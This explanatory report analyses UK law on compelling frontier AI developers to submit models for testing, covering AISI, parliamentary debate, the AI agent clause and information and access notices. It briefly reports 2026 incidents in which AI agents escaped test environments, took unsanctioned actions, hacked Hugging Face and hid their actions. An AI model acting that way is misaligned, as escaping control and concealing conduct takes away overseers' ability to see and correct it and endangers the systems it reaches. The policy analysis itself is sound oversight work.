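# Compulsion and enforcement powers for testing frontier AI models in the UK

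## Voluntary model testing in the UK and the case for legal powers

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models. It began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in February 2025. The companies that build frontier models let AISI test them by agreement, often before public release. No Act of Parliament requires a developer to hand over a model before release or to wait for AISI's results.

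Regulators in other fields have more powers. Ofcom can demand documents from a social media company, the financial regulators can make a bank pay for an outside expert's report on its failings, and a safety inspector can enter a factory and order a dangerous machine to stop. During 2026, a series of incidents with AI agents and a sudden interruption in AISI's access to American models prompted debate at Westminster over whether similar powers are needed for frontier AI.

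### What AISI does before a release

AISI's primary role is to test new types of model before and after release and to address any potentially harmful capabilities, according to the House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026). To measure what a model can do, staff set it tasks that could be misused to cause harm, such as breaking into a computer network, and record how far it gets. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* states that the purpose is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe these systems are. AISI also has specialists in adversarial machine learning, the study of how to make AI systems misbehave, who look for weaknesses in a model's safeguards and help developers strengthen them, according to its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

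An outsider can do little of this without the developer's help. The tester needs a version of the model that suits the test. A finished product refuses many dangerous requests, so testing the model's underlying ability requires a copy with reduced safeguards, while testing the safeguards requires the version that the public will get. If the developer retrains the model after the test, the results describe a version that will not be released.

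The tester also needs an interface, usually a remote connection, that allows a large number of runs, lets the model use software tools, and does not block testers for repeatedly asking about pathogens. Testing also takes time. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that AISI carried out 122 runs over four days in one set of cyber tests in late July 2026. Designing such tests and analysing the results take further time. Finally, the tester needs technical help from the developer's engineers, because a badly configured model scores poorly, and a low score can be mistaken for evidence that the model is safe.

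AISI can request all of this but cannot require it, and a worrying test result has no legal effect. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a House of Lords exchange of June 2026 in which a peer said that AISI had found ways round the safeguards of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch. According to the peer, some of the weaknesses could have let a user extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and Anthropic released the model anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent a launch. The minister began by pointing out, correctly, that AISI had tested both models before release, but this did not answer the complaint, which was about what happened after the test.

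### Where cooperation has fallen short

Public doubts about voluntary testing first arose within months of AISI's creation. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers had agreed to submit new models for testing before deployment. In May 2024, according to Computer Weekly, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee raised concerns about press reports that AISI had been unable to access some of them. The committee was relying on Politico's reporting and had not confirmed the refusals itself, but Research Professional News quoted it as calling the matter a "major concern". UKAuthority's *MPs committee sounds warning on AI governance* reported that the committee wanted the next government to name publicly any developer that did not submit its models. The committee's chair, Greg Clark, added that the government should be ready to legislate quickly if existing regulators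 turned out to lack the powers they needed.

A more serious failure came in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until the US government had reviewed them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the reason as "because they're American companies". *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, reports that officials wanted to make sure that US systems were secure before partners received them.

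The companies did not object, according to Politico, and Anthropic then limited AISI's access to its new model Claude Mythos 5.1, the Russian daily Kommersant reported in *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

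The interruption lasted about 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed itself, and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release without going against the White House. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) presented the change as a softening of the American stance on international safety work. The reversal allowed developers to cooperate but did not entitle AISI to access their models, and a second request from Washington could stop the sharing again.

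A British statute imposing a legal duty, backed by a fine, would have given a company a solid reason to turn down the White House's request. Under a binding American order, however, the company would face two incompatible legal demands and would probably obey the government of the country where it keeps its staff and models. Britain's leverage comes mostly from its market, because Parliament can set conditions on selling a model to British customers even where it has no power over the laboratory that built it.

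### From a manifesto promise to *Guardrails for growth*

Labour's 2024 manifesto, which Rough quotes, promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the King's Speech that July made a similar commitment. Civil servants began work on a bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* described the government as drafting legislation on the public-safety risks of frontier AI, and argued that AISI should not become a regulator.

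The bill was then delayed. In March 2025 Chi Onwurah, by then chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, warned that ministers might be sidelining legislation that would make safety testing mandatory. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports her suggestion that the delay reflected a wish to align more closely with the Trump administration. By October 2026, according to Rough, the government had introduced no legislation of the kind the manifesto described. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 had given it a narrower power to make regulations on AI safety, aimed particularly at illegal AI-generated content, but it had not yet used that power.

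Meanwhile, pressure from outside government grew. In July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body, called for a dedicated regulator with powers to compel access to models, set conditions for public release and intervene when harms emerge, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In September, Wingate's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules* (2026) reported that Britain had not signed a Finland-led declaration in favour of human control of AI and mandatory measures before release.

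The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by Labour's Liam Byrne, took up the subject in October. In a single day it heard from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety, then from representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, and then from AISI and senior officials. The committee published its findings on 18 November in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). It praised AISI as an internationally recognised centre of expertise and wanted to protect its cooperation with developers. It also concluded that, while cooperation stays voluntary, AISI cannot count on seeing a new model before its launch or on hearing about incidents, and nobody has to act if officials and the developer disagree about a model's safety.

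The committee identified ten gaps in the British framework. The two central ones are the lack of statutory powers for model access and the lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. The second gap can exist without the first. In the case discussed in the Lords in June, AISI had access to the model and the launch went ahead. Several of the other gaps concern what a testing body would need to know or require, including independent verification of developers' safety claims, safety evidence before release, mandatory incident reports, and controls on how companies use their own unreleased models. The committee thought no single law would be enough, and wanted targeted legislation alongside a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal offences for misuse and an international convention.

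The committee observed that most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is a difficulty for any testing statute, and a greater one for open-weight models, whose developers publish the model's internal parameters for anyone to download. Even if a British authority fines the developer, it cannot recover the copies people have already downloaded.

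The government had published no formal reply by early December 2026. It came closest on 30 November, when the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, appeared before the Liaison Committee, which brings together the chairs of the Commons select committees. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" on which he is seeking international agreement: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents; independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

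The third of these comes close to what the MPs wanted, and Burnham told them the experts might even work inside the laboratories. But he proposed no British law to secure it. His office said he had "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and was offering AISI's expertise to support them.

In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), a transcript of their exchange, Byrne pressed Burnham on whether the companies would cooperate. He said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence that an outside evaluator published about it. Burnham answered that some people in the laboratories were worried by the pace of development and thought intervention was needed. Burnham also read out a letter from AISI, which warned, while stressing its uncertainty, that capabilities could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

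### The ministers' case for voluntary testing

One of ministers' defences of the present arrangement is that the law already covers AI where people use it. When an MP suggested to the government in May 2026 that voluntary commitments were insufficient, the minister replied that various existing rules already govern AI systems "at the point of use" and cited the new powers over chatbots, in an exchange reproduced by Westminster Brief. This is a good answer for a biased hiring tool or a chatbot that produces illegal images, but a weaker one for a model that could be dangerous on its first day, because rules on use apply only once someone is using the model.

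Another ground is that ordinary security measures could have prevented the incidents of summer 2026, when AI agents belonging to several organisations escaped test environments or reached real systems without permission. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told the Commons as AI minister that existing security practice and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". He may well be right, but the dispute is over whether companies will adopt that practice unless someone checks.

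His statement also supports an argument he did not develop, because one of the incidents was AISI's own. During its July cyber tests, agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions, though AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI stopped the relevant work, investigated, published the results and began to tighten its controls. A developer that hands over an unreleased model with reduced safeguards can reasonably worry about the recipient's security, and a law compelling the handover would need to address that concern.

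The international argument against compulsion is probably the strongest. The risks are "inherently transnational" (Narayan), and no country can address them alone. AISI's standing with American companies and foreign governments depends on goodwill, some of which it might lose under a compulsory regime. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes an institute that keeps Britain in touch with the United States and China and is "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The argument has been weaker since September, when goodwill between AISI and the companies did not keep the access open, but it still has some force because diplomacy may have helped to restore that access.

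Ministers have been careful not to rule out legal powers. Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne on 23 September that the government was "keeping the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The main legislation in progress, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, has included a clause on loss of control of AI agents since October, but it is a cyber security measure and does not replace the bill that lapsed.

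### What a testing statute would have to contain

A law on testing would need four things to work. The first is a duty that sets out who owes what to whom and by when, for instance that a developer must let a testing body examine a frontier model before releasing it in Britain. The second is a power to check that the duty is met, such as a legal demand for documents or an access notice, which would require the developer to let the testing body run its own tests. The third is a sanction for developers that refuse or lie. The fourth is a route of challenge, so that a company that thinks a demand is unlawful or excessive can contest it in a court or tribunal.

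A duty on developers, a power to inspect, a sanction and a route of challenge each work badly if one of the others is missing. If nobody can check whether a developer has met its duty, officials have to take its word. A power without a sanction is close to what AISI has now, which is the ability to make requests. If officials can inspect a model but the developer has no underlying duty, they may find that the model is dangerous and have nothing to enforce. Without a route of challenge, a mistaken official could hold up a product worth billions, and companies would fight the regime by any other legal means available.

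The two central gaps the committee identified require different powers in this scheme. Securing access requires a duty to provide it and a power to check compliance. Stopping a release requires a further, much more intrusive power, so the route for challenging its use matters more.

British regulators in three fields already work with all four elements. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act 2023 (OSA), which requires online services to assess and reduce certain risks to their users. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act), which lets it write binding rules for an individual technology company with entrenched market power. The financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, supervise banks, insurers and other firms under the Financial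 Services and Markets Act 2000 (FSMA).

A hypothetical company, Developer D, has a worldwide turnover of £20 billion and plans to release a new frontier model in 30 days. AISI can currently ask D for the model, but it cannot compel D to provide it. D may agree at once, agree on day 25 but offer a version it has since changed, or decline without giving a reason. In every case, it may lawfully release the model on day 30. Under a statute, a demand that took six weeks to enforce would still come too late for this model. D's turnover would also matter, because British statutes often cap a company's fine at a percentage of its worldwide turnover, and each percentage point would be worth £200 million for D.

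## What UK law already lets the state demand of AI developers

Two measures from 2026 come closest to giving the British government legal power over AI developers. In October, ministers added a clause to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that deals with AI agents that escape human control. Section 248 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets ministers make regulations about AI and illegal content. Neither measure would give AISI a right to test a model before release.

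Both are framework powers, meaning that an Act of Parliament (primary legislation) authorises ministers to write detailed rules later in regulations (secondary legislation). Developers have nothing to comply with until ministers make those regulations.

### How the clause entered the bill

The bill updates the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. These require operators of essential services, such as hospitals and energy companies, and some digital services to secure their computer systems and report serious incidents. The government introduced the bill in November 2025, and the Commons passed it on 16 June 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. At the Lords second reading, which Westminster Brief reproduces, the minister said the rules would newly cover large data centres, companies that manage electricity flows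 to smart appliances, and firms that run other organisations' IT, but did not list AI developers as a separate category.

Some peers tried to bring AI developers under the bill. Baroness Kidron proposed adding "an AI product or service" to its definition of a digital service, to find out whether the definition already covered chatbots and large language models, as UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) explains. Lord Birt wanted to include companies that create or distribute software, according to UK Parliament's amendment papers. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, went further with a proposed clause headed "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers", listed in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee*. Peers also proposed an emergency power to shut AI systems down and personal liability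 for senior executives.

Ministers rejected the amendments covering AI vendors in early September, when the bill was in committee in the Lords, but their position had shifted by 12 October. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament that the government could not "rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" to manage the risks, and that it would consider how the bill could better protect essential services. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) added that ministers would look at loss of control and near-miss reporting. In the same announcement, Narayan told developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", though he had no legal power to make them follow that advice.

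Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled its own clause on 19 October. The Lords agreed to it on 26 October. The bill then had to finish its Lords stages and return to the Commons, because MPs must accept the Lords' changes before a bill can receive royal assent.

### The terms of the clause

The trigger is a compromise that may be due to a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. A compromise means something has already gone wrong with a computer system, such as an agent breaking into it. This fits the purpose Telecompaper reports, which is to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. An alarming test result would not be enough, since a model can show that it can break into a network without having broken into one.

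The words "may be due to" would let an investigator start work without first proving that an agent caused the damage. This is sensible, because the cause of an intrusion is often unclear until someone has examined the records. Rough recounts that in one of the incidents of summer 2026, agents running on an OpenAI model escaped an internal evaluation, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. A rule that required proof of the cause first would be hard to use in such a case.

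People lose oversight of an agent when they can no longer see what it is doing, and lose control when they can no longer stop or redirect it. On the ordinary meaning of the words, an agent that attacks a hospital on a criminal's instructions is still under someone's control, so the clause would not apply. But the hospital might not know at first that someone was directing the agent, and the low bar for an investigation would probably allow one to begin.

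The clause leaves definitions, including that of "AI agent", to regulations. The Cabinet Office describes agents as systems that can carry out complex tasks with little human supervision, but a press release does not settle the term's legal meaning. The regulations could cover only products that companies sell as autonomous agents, or they could also include an ordinary chatbot that a user has connected to an email account.

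Regulations under the clause could create powers to inspect, test and impose penalties. Smith (2026), in the UnHerd article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, takes the testing power to include both tests by the authorities and orders that developers test their own models. A developer ordered to test its own model would produce a report, but AISI would still have no access to the model.

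Ministers must consult before they make the regulations, and Parliament must approve them. MPs and peers can reject a set of regulations, though they rarely do, but they cannot normally amend it.

### Whether the clause reaches developers abroad

Smith reads the clause broadly and says it would let the government regulate AI companies "located anywhere in the world". If an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, or builds on an open-weight one, she says the developer could come within the bill as a critical supplier. On a narrower reading, the clause covers only the operators of essential and digital services, not the developers whose models they use. The government's October statements give the narrower reading some support, because they presented the change as protection for hospitals and utilities.

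According to the law firm Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the bill applies to the entities it lists if they provide relevant services in the UK, wherever they are established. An American company is therefore not exempt merely because it has no British office.

Her reading is weaker on what a company has to do to be covered. Building AI models is not in itself a regulated activity under the bill, so a developer would have to provide one of the listed services or be designated as a critical supplier. Companies are designated individually. Cyber Exchange's *What are the key areas of focus* (2025) describes a consultation and an impact assessment before designation. As introduced, the bill also required the company to supply a regulated operator directly, and the regulator had to conclude that an incident affecting the supplier's systems could seriously disrupt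 the economy or daily life.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers for a British electricity network could plausibly meet that test. The developer of an open-weight model probably could not, because the electricity company can download the model from a public website and run it on its own machines. The developer then supplies nothing directly to the company and may not know that the company uses the model. Smith's open-weight example is therefore doubtful, at least under the critical supplier route.

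The narrow reading also goes too far, because it leaves out critical suppliers. It better fits the bill's separate power to issue directions about risky suppliers, which binds the customer, not the vendor. The AI agent clause can probably reach a foreign developer whose service matters to an essential operator in Britain, but it does not make every frontier developer a regulated company. Its reach in practice will depend on the definitions ministers choose.

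### Section 248 and illegal content

Section 248 is already law but had not been used by mid-October 2026. Rough describes it as a power over AI safety, "particularly in relation to harms from illegal AI-generated content". Illegal content includes sexual images of children, which are a crime to make or possess whether they are photographs or AI-generated.

Regulations on illegal content could matter a great deal to a company that offers an image generator or a chatbot, but they would help much less with frontier model testing. They would cover what a model produces for its users, whereas AISI's most important tests measure what a model can do, such as break into a computer network. A model could be very good at that without ever producing an illegal image.

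The word "particularly" in Rough's summary leaves some room for argument, and a minister might try to use the section for broader safety rules. This would be legally risky because British courts tend to read a delegated power narrowly when its limits are in doubt. A developer could ask them to strike down regulations that went beyond what Parliament had authorised, and a duty to hand over unreleased models for tests of their hacking or biological capabilities would be an obvious one to challenge.

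### Developer D's model under both powers

Suppose AISI asks Developer D for its new model 30 days before release, and D refuses. The AI agent clause does not help, because no system has been compromised. Nobody outside the company has used the model yet. AISI may have good reason to suspect that the model is dangerous, perhaps because D's previous model was close to a worrying threshold, but suspicion about a model's abilities does not trigger the clause.

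The position changes if, on day 10, an agent running on the new model escapes a test in D's laboratory and gets into a British hospital's computer system. That compromise may be due to loss of control, and the model's unreleased status would not obviously matter. If regulations were in force and D came within them, inspectors might be able to examine the model. But they would be investigating after the event, and powers to inspect, test and penalise do not by themselves postpone a release, so D could still launch on day 30.

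D might also be a critical supplier already, because an electricity company relies on one of its older models. Its duties would then cover the systems behind that service. The new model is not part of the service yet, so D could meet those duties and still refuse AISI access to it.

Under section 248, too, D could refuse to let anyone test whether its model can plan a cyber attack. Ministers could perhaps require D to stop its products from generating illegal images, but D could comply without allowing that test.

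In any case, ministers could not use either power before D released its model if they had to start from nothing, because they would have to draft regulations, consult and obtain Parliament's approval. According to the UK Parliament list, Lord Clement-Jones wanted public consultations under the bill to last at least eight weeks unless the matter was urgent. An eight-week consultation that began on the day AISI made its request would end almost four weeks after the model's release.

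### Leaving the details to ministers

Smith's main complaint is that the clause received too little democratic scrutiny. The government introduced it at the last stage of the bill that allowed substantial amendments, and she expected the debate on 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it. She thinks the stakes are high because Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and she cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. If regulation adds to such delays, how much to regulate is a political decision, and the Lords approved the clause without knowing what the regulations would contain.

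The bill's timetable supports her. The Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which checks how much law-making power each bill gives ministers, reported on this bill on 21 July, three months before the AI agent clause existed. It already had objections. In response, Lord Clement-Jones tabled amendments that would have removed a power for ministers to change, by regulations, the consultation and scrutiny requirements for codes of practice under the Act. That power is particularly hard to defend because ministers could use it to loosen the safeguards on their own rules.

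The government's reply is that technology changes too quickly for Acts of Parliament. According to Raconteur, the policy paper that preceded the bill argued that ministers needed to update cyber rules rapidly as new threats emerged, subject to "certain safeguards". The bill's own progress is good evidence for this. Almost a year passed between its introduction and the Lords' agreement to the clause, and in that time AI agents went from a minor concern in the debate to the subject of an emergency response plan. If the bill had defined a dangerous model by its size or test scores in November 2025, that definition might well have been out of date before the Act came into force.

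But primary legislation can move fast when a suitable bill is already under way and ministers want the change. The Lords agreed to the AI agent clause only a week after the government tabled it. Regulations are quick only if someone makes them, and no one has used the power in section 248.

The reply is convincing about technical details, such as which capabilities a tester should measure or how to define an agent, because these will need regular revision. It is much less convincing about which companies must comply, how large a penalty they face, and whether an official can stop a release. These rules don't need to change with each new model, so a testing statute could set them itself and leave the technical definitions to regulations.

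## Notices requiring information

An information notice is a legal demand to hand over or generate documents, data or answers. Ofcom, the CMA and the financial regulators can send one, and Ofcom expects to use notices more often than its powers to inspect premises or commission expert reports. A similar power would let AISI, or whichever testing body Parliament chose, see what a developer already knows about its model.

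The three main powers to require information by notice are in sections 100 to 102 of the Online Safety Act 2023, section 69 of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and section 165 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000.

### Who receives a notice, and why

Ofcom can serve a notice on the provider of a regulated online service, on firms that handle its payments or advertising, and on app stores. It can also serve anyone else who appears to have the information or be able to obtain or generate it. The CMA's power is about as wide, covering any "person" whose information it considers relevant to its work on digital markets. The financial regulators' power is narrower. As amended, FSMA lets either of them serve an "authorised person", usually a firm with permission to carry on regulated financial business.

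The financial services model would be hard to apply to AI because nobody authorises developers, so Parliament would first have to define which companies the power covered. It could also miss others with useful information, such as the cloud company whose servers ran the model, a contractor hired to attack its safeguards, or a business whose network an escaped agent entered. Ofcom's wording would cover all of them.

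Ofcom can require only information that it needs to carry out one of its online safety functions, or to decide whether to do so. The Online Safety Act lists research and the drafting of guidance among the permitted purposes, so Ofcom can send a notice without suspecting the recipient of wrongdoing. A testing body would need to be able to do the same, since it would be asking about models that had not yet harmed anyone.

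An OSA notice must also explain why Ofcom wants the information, whereas section 69 does not require the CMA to give its reasons in the notice. A stated purpose is useful to the recipient because Ofcom will generally send a second notice or ask for consent if it later wants to use the material for something else, according to its *Online Safety Information Powers Guidance* (2025). Developer D, for example, would want to know whether its incident logs would be used to design a test or to build a case against it.

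### Contents, deadlines and the duty to generate information

All three Acts let the regulator describe a category of information instead of naming each document. A demand for all results of tests of a model's ability to find software vulnerabilities would be specific enough to answer, and would cover reports the testing body did not know existed. OSA and DMCC Act notices must also specify the form of the answer, when it is due and the consequences of ignoring the notice, which can include a fine.

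None of the Acts sets a deadline in days for responding to an ordinary notice. Ofcom chooses the deadline and can ask for information at regular intervals. Section 165 requires a "reasonable period" for responding, but it also lets an officer with written authorisation demand information "without delay".

Ofcom normally sends a draft notice first, so that the recipient can point out questions that are unclear or impossible to answer in time. With a release 30 days away, a week spent on a draft would use almost a quarter of the remaining time. Ofcom may skip this step when it wants standard information, sends similar notices to many firms, or fears that someone will destroy documents. A testing body could write one standard notice for all frontier developers, consult on it once, and then send it before each release without a draft.

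The OSA and the DMCC Act let the regulator require a firm to generate information as well as disclose it. If D had kept the records of 10,000 test runs but never calculated how often its model succeeded, the regulator could make D do the calculation. Under both Acts, the regulator can also order the firm to perform a test. The DMCC Act also lets the CMA order a firm to collect or keep information that it otherwise would not, and to say where any missing information is and why it has not supplied it. Section 165 covers only providing information and producing documents, so it is a weaker basis for demanding new measurements.

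### Privilege and self-incrimination

Neither Ofcom nor the CMA can use a notice to obtain material covered by legal professional privilege, which protects confidential communications with a lawyer made to get legal advice, and documents prepared mainly for litigation. Ofcom points out that sending a document to a lawyer does not make it privileged. A regulator could still demand an engineer's report on a failed safeguard, for example, if the engineer wrote it to get the safeguard fixed. Ofcom also expects a firm that withholds material to say briefly what it is and explain why the firm claims privilege.

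The case is harder when a lawyer commissions tests to advise D on its liability, because the correspondence may well be privileged. The testing body could still ask for the underlying run records if D holds them separately, and order D to produce its own analysis of them.

The law on self-incrimination is less settled. Sections 100 to 102 of the OSA make an exception for privileged material but none for answers that would incriminate the person giving them. Under EU competition law, regulators can demand facts and documents, including damaging ones, but cannot compel a company to admit that it broke the law. If the same approach applied here, a notice could require D to disclose that its model had escaped a test environment, but not to admit that the escape was a breach of duty.

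The DMCC Act deals with the problem for interviews by limiting how prosecutors can use the answers. Prosecutors can use a compelled statement against the person who made it in a prosecution for certain information offences under the Act. In any other prosecution, they can use it only if the person gives evidence that contradicts it and the defence raises the subject. A testing statute could adopt the same limit for written answers by individuals. Engineers would then have less reason to withhold information about an incident, and the testing body would still learn what happened.

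### Documents held abroad

The leading British case on foreign documents arose from an investigation the CMA opened in March 2022 into suspected collusion between carmakers over the recycling of old cars. The CMA soon sent notices under section 26 of the Competition Act 1998, an older power than section 69. The notices covered the British subsidiaries of BMW and Volkswagen and their German parent companies. BMW's subsidiary said it could not get its parent's documents. The parent refused to answer, arguing that the CMA had no power over it and that complying voluntarily could breach German and EU data protection law. The CMA fined the parent £30,000, plus £15,000 a day until it complied. Volkswagen's parent company challenged its own notice in court.

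The carmakers initially won in February 2023. In January 2024 the Court of Appeal unanimously reversed that result in *CMA v Volkswagen AG & BMW AG* (Flaux, Coulson and Green, 2024), holding that section 26 applies to companies abroad. The court reasoned that Parliament had banned cartels aimed at the British market wherever their members were based, so the power to investigate had to reach as far as the ban. Otherwise, conspirators could move offshore and be "more or less immune from investigation".

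The judges also held that when a corporate group acts as one business, competition law treats it as a single unit. A subsidiary that receives a notice must therefore respond on behalf of the whole group, even if it has no legal right to its parent's files.

Both carmakers appealed to the Supreme Court, but it never ruled, so the Court of Appeal's decision stands. On 4 June 2025 the CMA announced that the appeals had ended by agreement and that it had cut BMW's penalty for ignoring the notice to zero, according to the CMA's *Anti-competitive conduct in relation to vehicle recycling and advertising of recycling-related features* (2025). By then the CMA had closed the main investigation with fines of more than £77 million across the industry.

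The ruling helps the case for a testing power, but it interprets the Competition Act and would not automatically apply to a new statute. Flaux and colleagues warned against assuming that one Act should be interpreted like another. They had to distinguish a 2021 case, *KBR*, in which the Supreme Court refused to let the Serious Fraud Office use its own notices to get a foreign company's documents from abroad. Parliament can avoid the argument by expressly stating the power's reach. Section 69 covers information stored inside or outside the UK, and the OSA lets Ofcom demand documents wherever they are. McQuail, Ross and colleagues at the law firm RPC explain in *The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* (2024) that the CMA can also serve notices on people abroad who are under competition investigation or have a "UK connection".

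Suppose D has its laboratory in California and a sales office in London. If the testing statute borrowed the competition rule on groups, a notice served on the London office would bind the laboratory too. Enforcing the notice would be harder. The CMA accepted in court that a surprise inspection of foreign premises was "out of the question", and it would need a court's permission to pursue an unpaid penalty abroad. If the US government ordered D not to answer, D would probably argue that it had a reasonable excuse. The judges did not decide whether a conflicting foreign law provides one.

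Delay would be an even bigger problem. The Court of Appeal ruled 21 months after the CMA sent its notice to BMW, and a developer that contested a notice for that long could release several models in the meantime.

### A notice to Developer D

A notice that D received 30 days before release might list the items below. The "safety case" is the developer's written argument, with supporting evidence, that the model is safe enough to release.

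| Item | What D must provide | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation results | Scores and run records for every test of hacking, biological and autonomous capabilities, including abandoned tests. D must identify the model version, the tools it had and which safeguards were on. | Scores on day 4, records on day 10 |
| Safety case | The current version, the evidence behind it and any written objections from staff | Day 7 |
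| Incident logs | Each occasion when the model left a test environment or acted without permission, and each near miss | Day 4 |
| Known safeguard failures | Methods that defeated the safeguards, who found them and whether D has fixed them | Day 7, at a secure site |
| Changes since testing | Differences between the version D tested and the one it plans to release | Day 7, then weekly |
| Untested risks | Tests that D considered but did not run, with its reasons | Day 10 |

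The early deadlines are for material D should already have. Ofcom similarly staggers deadlines when some information will take longer to produce. The testing body would have everything except the later weekly updates by day 10, which leaves 20 days to read it, ask follow-up questions and run any tests of its own.

The version and tool details would help the testing body spot a low score caused by a poor set-up, and the weekly updates would show whether D had retrained the model since testing it.

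### The objection about burden and leaks

Developers can fairly object that the people best able to answer these questions are the engineers trying to finish the model. A large company may also receive overlapping demands from several governments. The OSA's main safeguard is that Ofcom's demands must be proportionate to the use it will make of the information. In practice, Ofcom considers the cost, the size of the firm and whether it can get the information elsewhere, and a central team tracks how many notices each firm has outstanding. Ofcom extends deadlines only for a good reason, such as the unexpected absence of a key employee.

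Section 69 does not expressly require proportionality, and Ofcom's guidance is not binding, so a testing statute should include a proportionality test. D, with a turnover of £20 billion, could hardly call the requests in the table above excessive, since most are for existing records. A proportionate notice to a start-up with 40 employees might require only the safety case, incident logs and details of known safeguard failures.

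The worry about leaks is more serious. D cannot refuse to answer an OSA-style notice because the material is commercially sensitive, but the regulator is restricted in what it can disclose. Section 393 of the Communications Act 2003 makes it a crime to disclose information that Ofcom has gathered about a business without that business's consent, unless an exception applies. The ban covers all such information, confidential or not, and also blocks freedom of information requests.

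The exceptions are fairly wide, however. Ofcom can disclose material if it considers this necessary for its online safety work, and can share it with overseas regulators on a list set by ministers. Those regulators cannot pass the material on or use it for another purpose without Ofcom's consent or a court order. An American developer would want to know which governments were on the list, and a testing statute should probably have a shorter list.

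Criminal penalties may deter officials from leaking, but they do little against hackers. A list of working methods for defeating a model's safeguards would be dangerous if leaked or stolen, and the July 2026 incident at AISI gave developers more reason to worry. An OSA notice can specify where, and to whom, a firm provides information. A testing body could use the same power to have its staff read the most dangerous items at a secure site without keeping a copy.

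### What a notice cannot uncover

Even a complete and honest reply is limited to what D has recorded or can be told to produce. If nobody at D has tested whether the model can help design a pathogen, D can truthfully answer that it has no evidence of such a risk. The OSA requires answers to be "accurate in all material respects", but an accurate account of a weak test, such as one where D gave the model poor instructions or stopped after ten attempts, meets that standard.

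The table's last item helps a little, because it requires D to disclose the gaps it knows about. Ofcom similarly expects a firm that lacks some information to explain why and describe where it looked. The powers to make a firm generate or collect information go further, since the testing body could order D to fill a gap. But officials would first have to think of the right question, and the test would still be run by D's staff, who know the model best but also have a launch date to meet.

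Notices could make records worse, because a company that knows officials can demand its test results has a reason to run fewer tests or write less down. The DMCC Act forbids destroying relevant information once a person knows or suspects that certain investigations are under way or likely, but this doesn't cover records that were never made. The OSA avoids part of the problem by requiring services to assess risks and keep records of the assessments, so Ofcom knows that certain documents should exist. A testing statute would need an equivalent duty on developers to test for named dangers and keep the results. Even then, the testing body would rely on the developer's own measurements unless it could examine the model.

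## Notices requiring access to a model before release

An access notice legally requires a developer to let the testing body run its own tests on a model, so officials do the work that the developer's staff would do under an information notice. If officials see something odd, such as a model failing a hacking task and then explaining how it could have succeeded, they can also follow it up without sending the developer another demand.

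No British regulator can issue a notice requiring access to an AI model before release. Several can order a company to run a test or let officials watch one. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to general-purpose models directly.

### What the notice has to specify

If the law required D only to "provide access", D could comply by providing an ordinary chatbot account that locks after ten questions about pathogens. The notice therefore has to specify the practical terms of access in advance.

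| Term | What a notice to D might require |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version D plans to release, with a digital fingerprint of its files |
| Safeguards | One copy as the public will get it, and one with reduced safeguards |
| Form of access | A remote connection, with any work on the weights done on D's own servers |
| Reasoning | The full working that the model writes before it answers |
| Volume | Capacity for 100 agent runs a day, with no blocking of dangerous topics |
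| Duration | From day 7 until release |
| Staff support | Two named engineers who reply within one working day |
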